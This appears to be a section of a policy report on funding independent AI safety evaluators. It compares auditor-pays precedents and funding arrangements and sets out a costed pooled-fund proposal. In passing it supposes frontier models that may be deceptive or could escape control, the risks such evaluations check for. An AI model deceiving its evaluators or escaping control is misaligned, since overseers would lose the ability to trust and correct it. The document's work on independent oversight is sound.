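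Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known case of this kind of shopping. Banks paid rating agencies to grade securities, many of them backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on the grades. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that failed to get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another. The securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed. The agencies' models had also underestimated how many mortgages could fail together, so payment was not the only reason the ratings were too high. But the government had officially designated these agencies, so licensing AI validators would not by itself stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

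Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from it. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Anyone judging an evaluator's independence should therefore ask about all its business with the developer, since the evaluation fee may be the smallest part.

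### Evidence on auditors paid by their clients

Two scandals can't show how common the bias is, because people rarely write about audits that went well. Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit managers, but they give no figures. The bias is also hard to measure from ordinary records, because companies with something to hide may seek out lenient auditors, and a lenient audit looks the same on paper as an audit of a well-run company.

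An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this difficulty. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, who published their results in 2013, chose some factories at random for a different system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

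This is strong evidence for changing the whole arrangement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditors and whether anyone checked their work. It may also be less relevant to AI, because a second team can measure the same chimney, while two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceptive. That makes leniency harder to prove in AI, which is a reason to worry more about incentives.

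### When developers pay directly

Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded evaluation but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had already proposed this in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

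The fee probably matters less than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Accenture is large enough to do without one evaluation contract, but it also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). If Accenture found the agent unsafe, it would have to explain its own use of it to clients. In their public letter of September, the evaluators said that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition.

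The companies that signed the White House accord are about to extend the practice of paying validators directly. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, cites a White House statement that they agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Committees within or alongside the companies' boards are to oversee the auditors, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). If a committee rather than the managers could hire and dismiss the auditor, the team behind a model would have less power over the people checking it, though the committee might still care about the company's share price.

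Laws can also let the developer choose its validator. The "Great American" draft in Congress would require each frontier developer to hire its own licensed verifier, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, has pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

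### Donations, free access and credits

METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies or their employees. In an older post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder was open to donations from these employees if they ranked below the senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR still accepts free computing credits and access to models, which make it dependent on developers in different ways. If a developer withdrew the credits, METR could use donations to pay for queries to public models, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model. Donors may also have ties to developers. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

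Unlike METR, the evaluator Transluce accepts donations from AI developers' employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. These gifts were unrestricted, and the companies themselves gave nothing. No single employer can cancel the gifts, but if the donors' wealth is mostly in company shares, a Transluce report that badly damaged Anthropic could also reduce Transluce's income. Transluce may also charge developers for evaluations if both sides disclose it, but had not done so by early November 2026.

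Donations have made much of the present work possible, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too small and unpredictable to support a whole field. Donors also decide which dangers get attention. A donor who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe may not want to pay a pharmacist to check a medication screen for wrong units.

### Governments and insurers

A government institute does not need to win contracts. Mint's *AI oversight* recommends the UK AI Security Institute because it has no commercial conflicts, more than 100 technical specialists, and a budget many times larger than that of its American counterpart, CAISI. The "Great American" draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. A government that wants AI investment, or thinks the dangers are exaggerated, can cut an institute's funding without disputing any of its findings.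 The White House's proposed cut to NASA's checkers showed how quickly this could happen.

Insurers have more reason than most to want an accurate finding, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could give developers lower premiums for undergoing credible outside assessments. There is a precedent in the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which originated when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

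But insurers care only about losses they have agreed to cover. If a policy pays at most $50 million and a flaw could cause $10 billion of harm, the insurer would pay for at most 0.5 per cent of it. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance, and want stronger liability laws so that developers need more cover. Insurance is therefore a more promising way to pay for checks on the hospital's agent than on whether a frontier model could escape control.

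### Trusts, mandatory fees and ordered reviews

Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. The board hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues report that the trust initially received $130 million over six years. That is about $22 million a year, enough for nine of the three-month validations priced at $2.4 million each. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end a contract. Meta can't take back what it has paid in, but the board needs further payments to continue, so Meta regains influence as the money runs down.

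Fees required by law avoid that weakness. In the United States, public companies and securities brokers must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors. The fees protect the PCAOB's income but leave issuer-pays in place for the audits themselves, because each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies, by contrast, have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) directly since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, and their fees support the agency's own review of their trial results. The FDA has some reason to keep these companies content, but a company that dislikes its reviewers can't hire others.

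A regulator can also order a review of one company. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a bank or other firm to be examined by a "skilled person" at the firm's expense. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and appointment by the FCA is clearly better for independence. The method suits incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, where a regulator with a similar power could have set the questions itself instead of leaving the investigators to agree them with OpenAI.

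The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, takes money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers. Two committees, independent of the funders and of each other, evaluate its projects. Funders with opposing interests can each watch for bias towards the other, although either could weaken the institute by withdrawing its funding.

The table compares these arrangements, and the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, on the same three questions.

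| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the validator | Who can cut the money off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment (Anthropic and Accenture) | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Donations with free access (METR) | Donors, with credits from developers | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors; developers can end the credits and access |
| Donations that include AI companies' staff (Transluce) | Donors | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors |
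| Government budget (UK AI Security Institute) | Taxpayers | Government | Government |
| Insurance discount | Developer | Developer, from assessors the insurer accepts | Developer, by giving up the discount |
| Irrevocable trust (Meta's Oversight Board) | Company, in advance | Nobody case by case; members have contracts with the trust | Company, but only for future payments |
| Fees for a supervisor (PCAOB) | Public companies and brokers | Each company picks its own auditor | Lawmakers for the supervisor; the company for its auditor |
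| Drug-review fees (PDUFA) | Drug companies | FDA, from its own staff | Lawmakers |
| Skilled-person review | The firm under review | FCA or the firm | FCA, by withdrawing the order |
| Joint funding (Health Effects Institute) | Government agency and industry | Not applicable; it funds research | Either funder, for its own share |
| Pooled fund (proposed) | Developers, by law | Fund administrator | Lawmakers |

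Drug review comes closest to what frontier AI needs, since the companies pay but don't choose the reviewer or control the money. Copying it exactly would mean building a large agency of evaluators at government salaries. The pooled fund is meant to achieve the same separation with existing evaluators.

### The pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to make AI companies pay a fee in advance into a common fund. One body would decide which validators are qualified. A fund administrator, housed within that body but with its own governance, would collect the fees, assign the validators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the validators would help run it, and a public authority would approve its budget.

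Validators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject technically inadequate plans, then compare the prices of the rest. A company could object to a validator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it could not choose the replacement. Validators would be paid in stages, for example when they deliver the evidence and again when they deliver the final report. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable finding or for reporting more failures.

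The proposal does not set an amount to collect. Koivula and Tlaie, who proposed a similar fund in 2025, suggested 0.05 per cent of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading developer. Capital spending is an awkward basis for a levy because a developer that rents its computers has little of it. A levy on research spending, including the computing used for research and training, would more closely reflect the cost of building models.

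Suppose four frontier developers each spend $20 billion a year on research and computing, and each releases six models a year that need a $2.4 million validation. The 24 validations would cost about $58 million a year. If validations took 60 per cent of the fund, the fund would need $96 million a year, which a 0.12 per cent levy on the developers' spending would raise. Each developer would pay $24 million. Kalkar and colleagues divide the fund into five accounts. The shares below are invented.

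| Account | What it pays for | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The assigned validations | 60% | $57.6 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, retesting and responses to incidents | 15% | $14.4 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for training, reusable tests and better access | 15% | $14.4 million |
| Public reporting | Combining and publishing findings | 3% | $2.9 million |
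| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and audits of the fund | 7% | $6.7 million |

The reserve would pay for other teams to repeat six of the 24 validations from the beginning. Neither the companies nor the original validators could veto this. Much like the auditors in Gujarat, a validator tempted to overlook a flaw would know there was a one in four chance that another team would redo the work. All 30 validations would occupy about 50 full-time evaluators, so the present workforce could staff a fund of this size.

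A levy of 1 per cent would raise $800 million, enough for 200 validations at the same split, not counting repeats. The validations would need more than 300 evaluators, far more than the field could supply at first. A law could start with a low rate and raise it on a published timetable, or let the fund carry unspent money into later years.

### Objections to the fund

Small companies might struggle if the fund charged them the full cost of each validation. A start-up that spent $50 million a year on research would owe $2.4 million for one model, or nearly 5 per cent of that spending. Under the 0.12 per cent levy it would owe $60,000, and larger developers would cover the rest. Kalkar and colleagues would base fees on the expected work but soften them with a sliding scale, as clothing brands do when they pay for factory safety under the International Accord. Large developers could reasonably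 object to subsidising a competitor with a risky model, which is an argument for charging that competitor somewhat more than the basic levy.

Allocation could also be slow. If bidding, the committee's decision and a company's objection took six weeks, and the validation another three months, the developer might have released two newer models before the report appeared. The administrator could avoid most of this delay by assigning a team to each developer in advance, so that the team could learn the company's systems and start as soon as a model was ready. The team might grow too friendly with the company's staff over time, so the administrator should replace it after a few years, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend for assessors who work with a single company.

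A harder problem is political control. Whoever appoints the administrator could favour validators with convenient views, or use assignments to harass a company the government dislikes. Fixed terms, published rules for assignments and a yearly outside audit would make such interference easier to see. Setting the levy in law would protect the fund from annual budget fights, though a majority of lawmakers could still abolish it. The fund would make validators less dependent on the companies but more dependent on the state, which seems a good trade as long as validators can publish and other funders can pay for rival assessments.

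The validators would also depend on the administrator for future work. If the administrator preferred cautious reports that annoyed nobody, the validators would learn to write them. Kalkar and colleagues propose basing future assignments partly on reviews of the quality of past work. The effect would depend heavily on whether the reviewers counted a missed flaw as worse than an unpopular finding.

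A compulsory levy needs a law, and no American state or federal law provides for one. Koivula and Tlaie would start without a law, by asking the Frontier Model Forum to bring the first companies together and an independent nonprofit to run the fund. This voluntary version could begin sooner, but any company could leave after a bad report. In the worked example, one departure would remove a quarter of the money.

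A trust could make a voluntary fund more stable. If the four developers paid three years of contributions in advance, the trust would start with $288 million that none of them could take back, and its trustees could appoint the administrator. Companies that support pooled funding could do this without waiting for lawmakers. The contract should require them to top up the trust each year so that it always holds at least two years of funding. A company that stopped paying then couldn't quickly halt the validators' work.
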